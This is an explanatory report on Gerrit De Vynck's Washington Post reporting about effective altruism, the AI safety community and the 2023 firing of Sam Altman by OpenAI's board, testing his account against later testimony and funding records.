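# Gerrit De Vynck's reporting on effective altruism, the AI safety community and the politics of AI labs

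## Who is Gerrit De Vynck, and what did he cover?

Gerrit De Vynck is a technology journalist who has covered Google and artificial intelligence (AI) for The Washington Post from San Francisco. When the board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, De Vynck was one of three Post reporters who wrote about it the next day. He had already reported on Silicon Valley's argument over whether AI might one day destroy humanity. His stories touch on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. They also deal with the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, nonprofits and lab staff who work to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm.

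### From BlackBerry to Google to AI

Before the Post, De Vynck spent at least seven years in business news. Roush reports in *Bloomberg’s De Vynck moves to Google beat; Carville to cover IBM* that he joined Bloomberg News in June 2013 and spent three years covering Canadian telecom, media and technology companies, including BlackBerry. From September 2017 he covered IBM and East Coast start-ups and venture firms, then began covering Google and its parent company, Alphabet, still in New York. Fortune's index of the Bloomberg stories it carried under his name, *Gerrit De Vynck*, runs to October 29, 2020, when he reported a 6% jump in Alphabet's shares.

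De Vynck took the AI and algorithms beat at the Post, according to *Gerrit De Vynck*, an entry in Prowly's database of media contacts. The beat is older than the chatbot boom. The Post gave it to an earlier reporter, Greg Bensinger, in February 2019, and the announcement on Talking Biz News said he would cover how Google and other powerful companies use algorithms "to influence what we buy, where we live and with whom we work." In an undated advertisement for a similar job, also on Talking Biz News, the Post asked for someone with sources at Google and said the work would center on competition, data collection, privacy and disinformation.

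De Vynck came to the dispute over AI doom as a reporter who covered companies, and his sources reflect that. He quotes executives, investors, anonymous engineers and a few scientists.

### The stories

*The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley* appeared in May 2023, the week Altman testified to Congress about the dangers of AI. In it, De Vynck reported that respected scientists were increasingly taking up the formerly fringe belief that machines could suddenly surpass people and decide to destroy them. He also wrote that many engineers inside the big companies did not think an AI takeover was a worry for the present, relying on conversations with unnamed employees and on Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab of the AI start-up Cohere. Hooker said that far more working researchers concentrated on current risks than on existential risk (the risk of human extinction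 or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). Neither she nor De Vynck cited a survey, so the claim about numbers is best read as the impression of well-placed people.

De Vynck also profiled James Manyika, Google's new head of "tech and society," who had the job of talking about AI's downsides at the company's otherwise upbeat developer conference. The profile discusses how many of the industry's leaders rush to build more powerful systems while warning of the dangers and asking governments to regulate them, an oddity that recurs throughout De Vynck's beat.

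De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) published *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* on November 18, the day after OpenAI's board removed Altman.

The table lists these alongside later headlines on OpenAI, Anthropic and AI law. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, is an OpenAI rival that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

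| Date | Story | Byline | Text or headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley | De Vynck alone | Full text, in The Spokesman-Review |
| 2023 | Profile of James Manyika of Google | De Vynck | Reprint in The Herald of Zimbabwe |
| November 18, 2023 | Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry | De Vynck and colleagues (Nitasha Tiku, Pranshu Verma) | Full text, in a copy on an Italian university's server |
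| September 2024 | California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI bill in a win for Big Tech | Under his name at Prowly, no co-authors given | Headline and summary |
| October 2024 | White House orders Pentagon and intel agencies to increase use of AI | As above | Headline and summary |
| November 2024 | AI companies get comfortable offering their technology to the military | As above | Headline and summary |
| November 2024 | Musk expands legal assault on OpenAI to also target Microsoft | As above | Headline and summary |

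The 2024 rows call for some caution. Prowly gives no dates, so the months in the table are those of the events. Its list for De Vynck also includes a report on the death toll of Hurricane Helene, which is outside his technology beat. He may have helped on a big news day, or the database may assign stories loosely. An entry there is good evidence of what he was working on, but weak evidence that he wrote a given article. The subjects in the table do fit his beat. The California bill would have required companies to test the most powerful AI systems before release, and technology executives opposed it. The story on military work covered Meta and Anthropic making it easier for American forces and intelligence agencies to use their systems.

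### The cuts of February 2026

On February 4, 2026, the Post laid off more than a third of its newsroom. Its publisher and chief executive, Will Lewis, resigned three days later, according to OPB's *‘Washington Post’ CEO resigns after going AWOL during massive job cuts* (2026). The Post did not disclose how many journalists it had laid off, but DW cited a New York Times figure of around 300.

The layoffs cut technology coverage heavily. *The Washington Post is retreating from Silicon Valley when it matters most* reported that the technology desk lost 14 people, including reporters covering Amazon and artificial intelligence, and described the San Francisco bureau as a shell. Drew Harwell, a Post technology reporter, counted a drop from 80 people to 33 in the wider team for technology, science, health and business. Yet on the day of the layoffs, the paper's editor, Matt Murray, told the staff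 that technology would be among the smaller paper's priorities, according to Washingtonian's *The Washington Post laid off one third of its staff* (2026).

The layoffs included Nitasha Tiku, De Vynck's co-author on the Altman story, who had covered Silicon Valley culture for the Post since 2019 (Roush, 2026, *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs*). A day later, Roush (2026, *Tech reporter Kelly among Washington Post layoffs*) reported that Heather Kelly, who worked from San Francisco, had also lost her job. James Graff, the technology policy editor, also left, ending a 45-year career (Roush, 2026, *Tech policy editor Graff departs Washington Post*).

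Whether De Vynck kept his own job is harder to establish. *Gerrit De Vynck*, a speaker page on the site of the conference company HumanX, describes him as a technology reporter at the Post, next to an advertisement for the company's March 2027 event. A copy of the page from June 2026 already described him that way. But the page is weak evidence, because HumanX used the same biography, word for word, in its report on the 2025 conference and may never have updated it. Only a Post byline dated after the layoffs would settle the question.

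### The Post's own ties to the companies

The Post has business ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies on this beat. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, which invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and the paper has a content partnership with OpenAI. The Post disclosed these ties in an article about Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). The next day's article, which the Inquirer ran as *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* (2026), again disclosed Bezos's ownership and the OpenAI partnership in a single parenthesis.

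Amazon has more at stake in Anthropic than its investment. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, described Anthropic as crucial to Amazon's plans for custom chips. Bezos therefore has a financial reason to care how Anthropic fares. The newspaper also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic's main rival. There is no evidence that either tie influenced anything De Vynck wrote.

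### Effective altruism and the fear of AI

De Vynck's May 2023 feature describes effective altruism in passing, as "a philanthropic movement that is popular with wealthy tech entrepreneurs." The November 18 story mentions a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety without naming it. Neither article explains why people who set out to do good through charity came to worry about AI.

Effective altruists compare causes by how much good a given sum of money, or a working life, can do. For a charity that hands out malaria nets, the comparison is fairly concrete. Part of the movement extended it to people who do not exist yet. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains this step through the philosopher William MacAskill, who asks readers to consider the welfare of the vast number of people who may live over the coming millennia. If the future held a trillion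 people, to pick a number for illustration, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation, more than almost any ordinary charity could hope to save. On this reasoning, even a small chance that AI wipes out humanity makes preventing it as urgent as fighting climate change.

The calculation's weak point is its inputs. Nobody can measure how many people the future will hold, how likely AI is to end it, or how much any particular grant lowers that likelihood, and a sum built on such loose numbers can justify a great deal. Some critics object to the whole outlook. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, helped coin the term TESCREAL for the cluster of philosophies she sees behind it, and Prospect also uses the word critically. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known paper about language models argued that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts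 from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting people and centralizing power. Researchers in this camp, often called AI ethics, work on present harms like biased or false output.

A person can fear AI without caring about the distant future. In De Vynck's feature, Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had recently left Google, estimates that smarter-than-human AI could arrive in five to 20 years; he had earlier thought 30 to 100. Anyone who accepts the shorter estimate and thinks such a system might escape control has reason to worry about people who are alive now. That is one reason the AI safety community overlaps with effective altruism but is a different group.

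The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that De Vynck called "closely tied" to effective altruism, is also part of the AI safety community. It has studied existential risks since 2014 and began working on the danger from AI in 2015 with a grant from Elon Musk. In March 2023 its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, helped lead an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training new AI models. The letter had 27,000 signatures by May. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computer science's highest award, and Musk, who was buying the equipment for his own AI company at the time. Signing the letter was therefore not a reliable sign of a person's philosophy or plans.

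ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) describes the quarrel as a clash among small subcultures in Silicon Valley's AI sector. Some see AI as an existential risk, and others believe they must race ahead with it. Investors in the second camp, such as Marc Andreessen, agree with the safety community that AI could become enormously powerful, but they expect it to bring abundance and fear that regulation will get in the way.

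Altman did not clearly belong to any one camp. He warned Congress of serious harm and asked for regulation, yet he declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought lacked "technical nuance." He said OpenAI released its tools early so that people could find and fix the problems before the technology grew more powerful. That plan seems sensible to people who expect the danger to come gradually, but much worse to those who think the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from, or that each release speeds up a race between companies.

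### A nonprofit in charge of a company

At most companies the chief executive would have settled such a disagreement, but OpenAI's structure gave someone else the final say. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that meant to build superhuman AI safely and keep it away from corporations and foreign adversaries. De Vynck and colleagues explained in their story on the firing that in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. If the cap were ten times the investment (an invented figure), someone who put in $1 million could take out at most $10 million, however valuable the company became.

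The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary and could fire its chief executive. The board's independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in exchange for special access to the technology but had no seat on the board.

The board had also shrunk. Musk left it in 2018, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left in March 2023. By November there were six directors. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief researcher Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Tasha McCauley of the Rand Corporation. Toner's and McCauley's think tanks received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. A majority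 required four votes, so the three outsiders needed only Sutskever's to remove Altman, and Microsoft had no vote to stop them.

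## How did he explain the firing of Sam Altman, and has the explanation held up?

De Vynck, Nitasha Tiku and Pranshu Verma attributed the firing to a clash between Altman, who was pushing to turn OpenAI into a big business, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief researcher, who feared for its commitments to safety. But three of the four directors who voted Altman out have since said under oath that they did so mainly because they had stopped trusting what he told them. They brought up safety mostly to explain why his honesty mattered so much.

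### The story of November 18

De Vynck and his colleagues attributed their explanation to "people familiar with the matter," but did not say whether those people sat on the board, worked at OpenAI or had heard it from someone else. They had better evidence for the commercial push itself. At OpenAI's first developer conference, earlier that month, Altman had announced a store for custom chatbots and a plan to share revenue with their makers. The company had also been hiring product staff aggressively. The reporters saw the dispute as part of a larger conflict between a race to dominate the market and a "near-religious movement" to keep AI under human control.

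| Kind of evidence | From whom | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous sources | "People familiar with the matter" | The thesis that commerce collided with safety |
| Anonymous sources | Individuals close to OpenAI's staff and internal discussions | The firing surprised the company; some employees disliked the focus on consumer products and revenue |
| Text messages shared with the Post | OpenAI research scientists | They had "no idea" it was coming |
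| Internal memo obtained by the Post | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Safety practices were not the reason |
| Public posts on X | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Sutskever delivered the news to Altman |
| Public posts on X | Investors and technology executives | Anger at the board, and eagerness to fund Altman's next venture |

Most of this concerns how people reacted. The reporters also used older public remarks by two directors. Adam D'Angelo had told Forbes in January that he saw "no outcome" in which OpenAI became one of the five biggest technology companies, and Sutskever had said on a podcast that data centers much smarter than people might exist within five to 10 years. These remarks give some sense of the two men's outlook, but they don't explain why the board voted to fire Altman in November.

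The story's unnamed sources and Lightcap gave different accounts of the board's motive. In a memo to staff that Saturday, Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with OpenAI's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices," and called the firing "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board." De Vynck and colleagues quoted him a few paragraphs after stating their thesis and did not try to reconcile the two.

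The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since the directors could have accepted OpenAI's safety practices and still disliked its direction. But Lightcap did not describe a dispute over direction either. His knowledge was second-hand, since he was not a director and OpenAI's senior executives, surprised by the decision, had been questioning the board about it. He also had to calm a frightened workforce. Still, readers knew who he was and roughly how he got his information, which was not true of the people behind the thesis.

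The board's own reason, which OpenAI announced on November 17, was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which hindered the directors in doing their job. De Vynck and colleagues did not quote that statement, although it is much more consistent with Lightcap's memo than with their thesis. They did concede that "questions remain" about what had prompted the decision.

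Their competitors gave much the same explanation. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced the conflict to disagreements over how fast Altman was popularizing and selling AI, and also said the full story was not yet known. Deccan Herald's *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI* added a more personal motive. Two people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he objected to what he saw as his shrinking role in the company.

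### Five days to Altman's return

The directors fired Altman by video call at noon on Friday, November 17. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman then quit the company. By Saturday investors were trying to bring Altman back. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, who announced his appointment at 1 a.m. on Monday.

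In a follow-up that Monday, Tiku, Verma and De Vynck reported that more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reappointed him. The count had reached 747 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Employees did not necessarily sign because they trusted Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later told a jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever also signed, three days after delivering the news of the firing.

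On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back. OpenAI's statement, preserved in Willison (2023), named a new board of Bret Taylor as chairman, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the firing to keep a seat. The new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer and promised an independent review of what had happened.

### What the directors and executives said later

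Shear was the first insider to contradict the safety explanation in public under his own name. In the statement announcing his appointment, Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety." That wording doesn't rule out a broader unease about safety, and Shear was relying on what the directors had told him. But he also wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. If the directors had fired Altman to stop the company from selling its technology, they would probably not have offered his successor that support.

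Over the following weeks, other reporters described the quarrels behind the board's complaint about candor. The New York Times reported that Altman had clashed with the director Helen Toner over a paper she co-wrote that criticized OpenAI. According to The New Yorker, he then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her, and when they compared notes, some concluded that he had misrepresented their views to one another. A person familiar with Altman's side told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

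In December, within a month of the November 18 story, Tiku, one of its three reporters, added a motive that it lacked. In a Post story written without De Vynck, she reported that a small number of senior leaders had gone to the board that fall with complaints that Altman was psychologically abusive and was creating chaos and delays, and that the complaints were a major factor in the firing.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the firing, rejected the November explanation after interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the old board's public statement, including its sentence about candor, accurately described its reasons.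 It faulted the directors for acting in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

OpenAI published only a summary of the review, though Taylor told reporters it had found that the old board "acted in good faith," according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). A committee of the new board, which had come in as part of the deal to bring Altman back, commissioned the review, but the departing directors had also demanded an inquiry, as the journalist Ronan Farrow recounted in Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Sworn testimony has since supported the finding about lost trust. The flat denial that safety played any part is harder to accept, because outsiders cannot see the evidence for it.

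Toner gave her side in a podcast in 2024 and repeated some of it at trial two years later. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she attributed the firing to a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act. She also said that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little.

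In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an article by its reporter Keach Hagey, whose book on OpenAI was about to come out. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, describes conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances among the people involved. Lawyers later read two passages of the article to Sutskever while he was under oath. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board willing to replace Altman. He corrected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

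### Sutskever's own account

The November thesis was largely about Sutskever's motives, so his testimony is the best test of it. He testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich insiders. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He did not send the memo to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear."

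Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but held back because it did not seem feasible until several directors had left and a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." This change in the board helps explain the timing in a way the developer conference does not.

The deposition also revealed weaknesses in the case against Altman. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever also relied on her word when he wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. She got that information from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked him about it. He didn't question several other people named in the memo either, and testified that "It didn't occur to me." He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

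One part of the memo did touch on safety. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model. Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Accusing Altman of lying about a safety procedure is different from saying that the model was dangerous or that the company was moving too fast.

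At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever drew the connection more directly. He testified that the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal," and he counted building AGI safely among such goals (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He had also said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Although he now runs a rival company, he had a great deal to lose by damaging OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible.

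### The New Yorker investigation and the trial

Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). The memos included some by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Amodei is a competitor, which is a reason for some caution. But if he wrote his memos while he still worked at OpenAI, distrust of Altman began before ChatGPT and the rush to sell it.

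A month later, three more insiders described the same problem to the jury in Musk's case. Murati said she worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another," as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Toner cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said there was "no one single cause," according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Tasha McCauley, the fourth director behind the firing, blamed Altman's behavior for "repeated crisis events." She also worried that the nonprofit's board was losing real oversight of the company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

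These witnesses agree, but they are not fully independent. Sutskever's memo drew heavily on Murati and helped persuade Toner and McCauley. When Musk's lawyer listed the four who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, Altman replied that he did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. He told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

### How much of the thesis stands

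The rift De Vynck and his co-authors described was real. The news site The Information reported within days that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Campbell testified that she had seen the company shift from research toward commercial products. The reporters were also right that Sutskever wanted Altman gone, and that most of the remaining directors cared more about the dangers of AI than about building a large business.

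The November 18 story was wrong to treat the rift as the cause of the firing. It doesn't mention the alleged lying, the attempt to replace Toner or the executives' complaints, which have turned out to be the core of the case against Altman. Reporters could not have learned some of this within a day of the firing, but the board's sentence about candor was already public, and Lightcap's memo pointed the same way.

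Accounts differ on how much safety concerns contributed to the board's distrust of Altman. WilmerHale ruled them out as a cause, while McCauley and Sutskever both raised them under oath. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a director can have no objection to any particular product and still decide that a chief executive who controls what the board knows is too great a risk when the technology may become dangerous. On that reading, the November story was right that the directors cared about safety but wrong to present it as the subject of the dispute.

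Whether Altman deceived the board is also disputed. For example, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, testified that no board should tolerate such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyer's account was accurate.

### Was it an effective altruist coup?

People were calling the firing a coup within hours. At a staff meeting that Friday, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover," according to a report from The Information quoted in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, an online discussion thread. De Vynck and colleagues ended their story with an X post by the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who called it "a board coup." McCauley testified that the directors heard secondhand that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees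 to say there had been "an evil coup."

None of those remarks mentioned effective altruism. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, raised the possibility in a post quoted by Roberts (2023) in Fortune, writing that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup," the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value. ("EA" is effective altruism, and a "decel" is someone who wants to slow technology down.) The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* blamed the firing outright on an ideology that it linked to all the remaining directors. It dismissed an OpenAI spokesman's denial that any board member was an effective altruist.

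Some facts support the claim, including Toner's and McCauley's professional ties to Open Philanthropy. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the merger, and recalled her telling executives, in effect, that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

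According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call with Anthropic and said Sutskever was wrong to remember the other directors as favoring a merger. Sutskever said the talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The talks came after the vote to fire Altman, so they are weak evidence of why the directors fired him.

The evidence about how the firing began does not fit a plot by the movement. Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman on their own. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and Sutskever thought it was most likely D'Angelo who had asked him for the memo. Sutskever had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley that year and had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy. He thought her paper praising Anthropic was close to "obviously inappropriate"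 for an OpenAI director, and he had once supported removing her from the board.

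## What did he report about effective altruism's money and its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic?

In the November 18 story, De Vynck, Tiku and Verma reported that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had put $30 million into OpenAI and gained a board seat. The man who took the seat was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. Two of the directors who fired Altman worked at think tanks that Open Philanthropy supported. Public records confirm most of this, but the reporters were wrong to call the $30 million an investment, and they did not say who had funded Anthropic.

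### The $30 million

De Vynck and colleagues wrote that Open Philanthropy "invested" the money to gain the seat and push OpenAI toward safety. When it recommended the payment, Open Philanthropy (2017) confirmed the amount, $10 million a year for three years, and the seat, which went to its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. It also confirmed the motive, writing that it expected most of the benefit to come from the chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues."

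The money, however, was a gift. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, also records it as a grant for general support. In 2017 OpenAI was purely a nonprofit and had no shares to sell. It created its for-profit subsidiary two years later. The donation brought no financial return from ChatGPT, so "invested" suggests a financial motive that Open Philanthropy did not have. Open Philanthropy itself used the verb loosely, though, writing that it was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact."

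Open Philanthropy feared advanced AI but funded OpenAI because it reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI roughly once a week and argue for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He and one other director would oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

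### Karnofsky's seat and Toner's

The story correctly reported that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei and that he left OpenAI's board in 2021, after she and her brother Dario had left to start Anthropic. But the ties were older and closer than that. Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. At the end of its account of the grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its director, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela.

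Daniela Amodei later joined OpenAI, and both siblings became vice presidents there after Karnofsky had joined the board. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky directed, had no financial stake in OpenAI, but he has since disclosed that his wife held equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The statement that Helen Toner "occupies the board seat once held by" Karnofsky is harder to confirm. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on September 8, 2021, without mentioning him or any seat reserved for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky has said the grant came with a seat for "a few years." OpenAI's website dropped his name around the time it added hers, so she did follow him on the board. But there is no public record that Open Philanthropy had a right to choose her, and Altman said in the announcement he was "delighted" to have her.

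OpenAI's announcement also shows that Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which would have strengthened the reporters' case. They mentioned only that Open Philanthropy backed her think tank and that she had spoken at the movement's conferences.

### The directors' employers

Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of the funding for Toner's employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), so "backed" understates its role. It recommended $55 million over five years to launch the center in January 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. A later grant of $42 million brought the center's total funding to just over $100 million, according to an article on CSET's site.

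The tie through Tasha McCauley's employer, the Rand Corporation, is looser. Open Philanthropy lists a $2.5 million gift to Rand in 2025, but that doesn't establish that it was funding Rand in 2023. McCauley had only an adjunct post there, which she had taken up that year, and Rand is a large institution with many other sponsors.

She had a much more direct link to effective altruism. She had been a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity behind several of the movement's main organizations, since 2021 and still held the post when she voted to fire Altman. The story said only that she was "also involved in the work."

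That phrase is vague partly because the reporters chose not to name effective altruism. Without the name, Post readers could not easily tell that the funder, the conferences and McCauley's "work" all belonged to the same movement. Two days after the story appeared, *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) named the movement and both directors.

### Who paid for Anthropic

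The November story called Anthropic "an AI start-up more focused on safety" and did not mention its investors, who included some of the best-known donors to effective altruism and AI safety. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also took part. In its next round, in 2022, Anthropic raised $580 million, with Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead investor. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors until FTX collapsed in November 2022.

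The reporters called a donation to OpenAI an investment, but left out the people who had actually bought shares in its rival, Anthropic. The omission matters most for Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which had provided most of the money for one OpenAI director's employer. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic by the time the board fired Altman. That doesn't show that he had anything to do with the vote, but a reader weighing the directors' independence would want to know it. De Vynck does not appear to have covered these investments in another story.

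Nitasha Tiku, one of his co-authors, had already named several of the same donors in a July 2023 Post report on student AI safety clubs, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. She mentioned effective altruism, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and noted that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic. Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to work against rogue AI. Student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus as much as $100,000 for their group's expenses.

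Tiku also described how the money was meant to buy influence, with the young people taking jobs at top companies and pressing for change from inside. That influence would be slower and more diffuse than a board seat. She cited critics of the movement, including Timnit Gebru, who said the conversation had been "hijacked." Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that biased algorithms and rogue AI both stem from systems not behaving as their programmers intended. After the article came out, Open Philanthropy's staff thanked Tiku for letting them respond to some points before publication and defended the students' work as a serious answer to a neglected danger.

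### Influence or control?

De Vynck and his colleagues did not claim that anyone at Open Philanthropy told the directors how to vote. Others inferred something like that from the same ties when they called the firing an effective altruist coup.

The inference is weak because AI safety was a small field and one grantmaker paid for much of it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding," according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Many people who made a career in the field would have had some link to Open Philanthropy, so the link alone is little evidence of whose wishes they followed.

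Marriage is also a poor guide to a person's views. Karnofsky has complained that people infer his opinions from his wife's job, and said that they have been wrong more than once. People in these circles don't act as a bloc either, and some of Anthropic's fiercest critics are effective altruists. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization in order to serve Anthropic's interests.

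People can think the ties matter without believing in a plot. Organizations have rules on conflicts of interest because outsiders cannot check a director's motives. A director whose spouse runs a competitor may vote honestly and still owe the public an explanation. Karnofsky accepted this, citing a potential conflict when he left OpenAI's board. When he later began to explore safety standards for AI companies, he said his wife's position might limit him to giving advice or keep him out of the subject altogether.

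The reporters were therefore right to print the ties, and printing more would have been better. The ties are good evidence that these people shared an outlook and could easily reach one another, but weak evidence that a funder or a rival company steered the vote, which also needed Sutskever's support.

### Anthropic's distance from the movement

Anthropic's leaders have since played down their connection to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was not an expert on it and thought the name "a bit of an outdated term." Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization."

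Critics within the movement called this evasive. They pointed out that Dario Amodei was one of the first people to sign the movement's pledge to give away at least 10% of one's income, and that the couple's 2017 wedding website described them both as "excited about effective altruism." Some people thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website. The critics' stronger point was that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with considerable power over the company, then included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

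One Anthropic employee, who identifies as an effective altruist, agreed that the quotations were misleading on their own but had some sympathy for people when journalists search their old statements for contradictions. The company's staff are still interested in effective altruism. Transformer reported that nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

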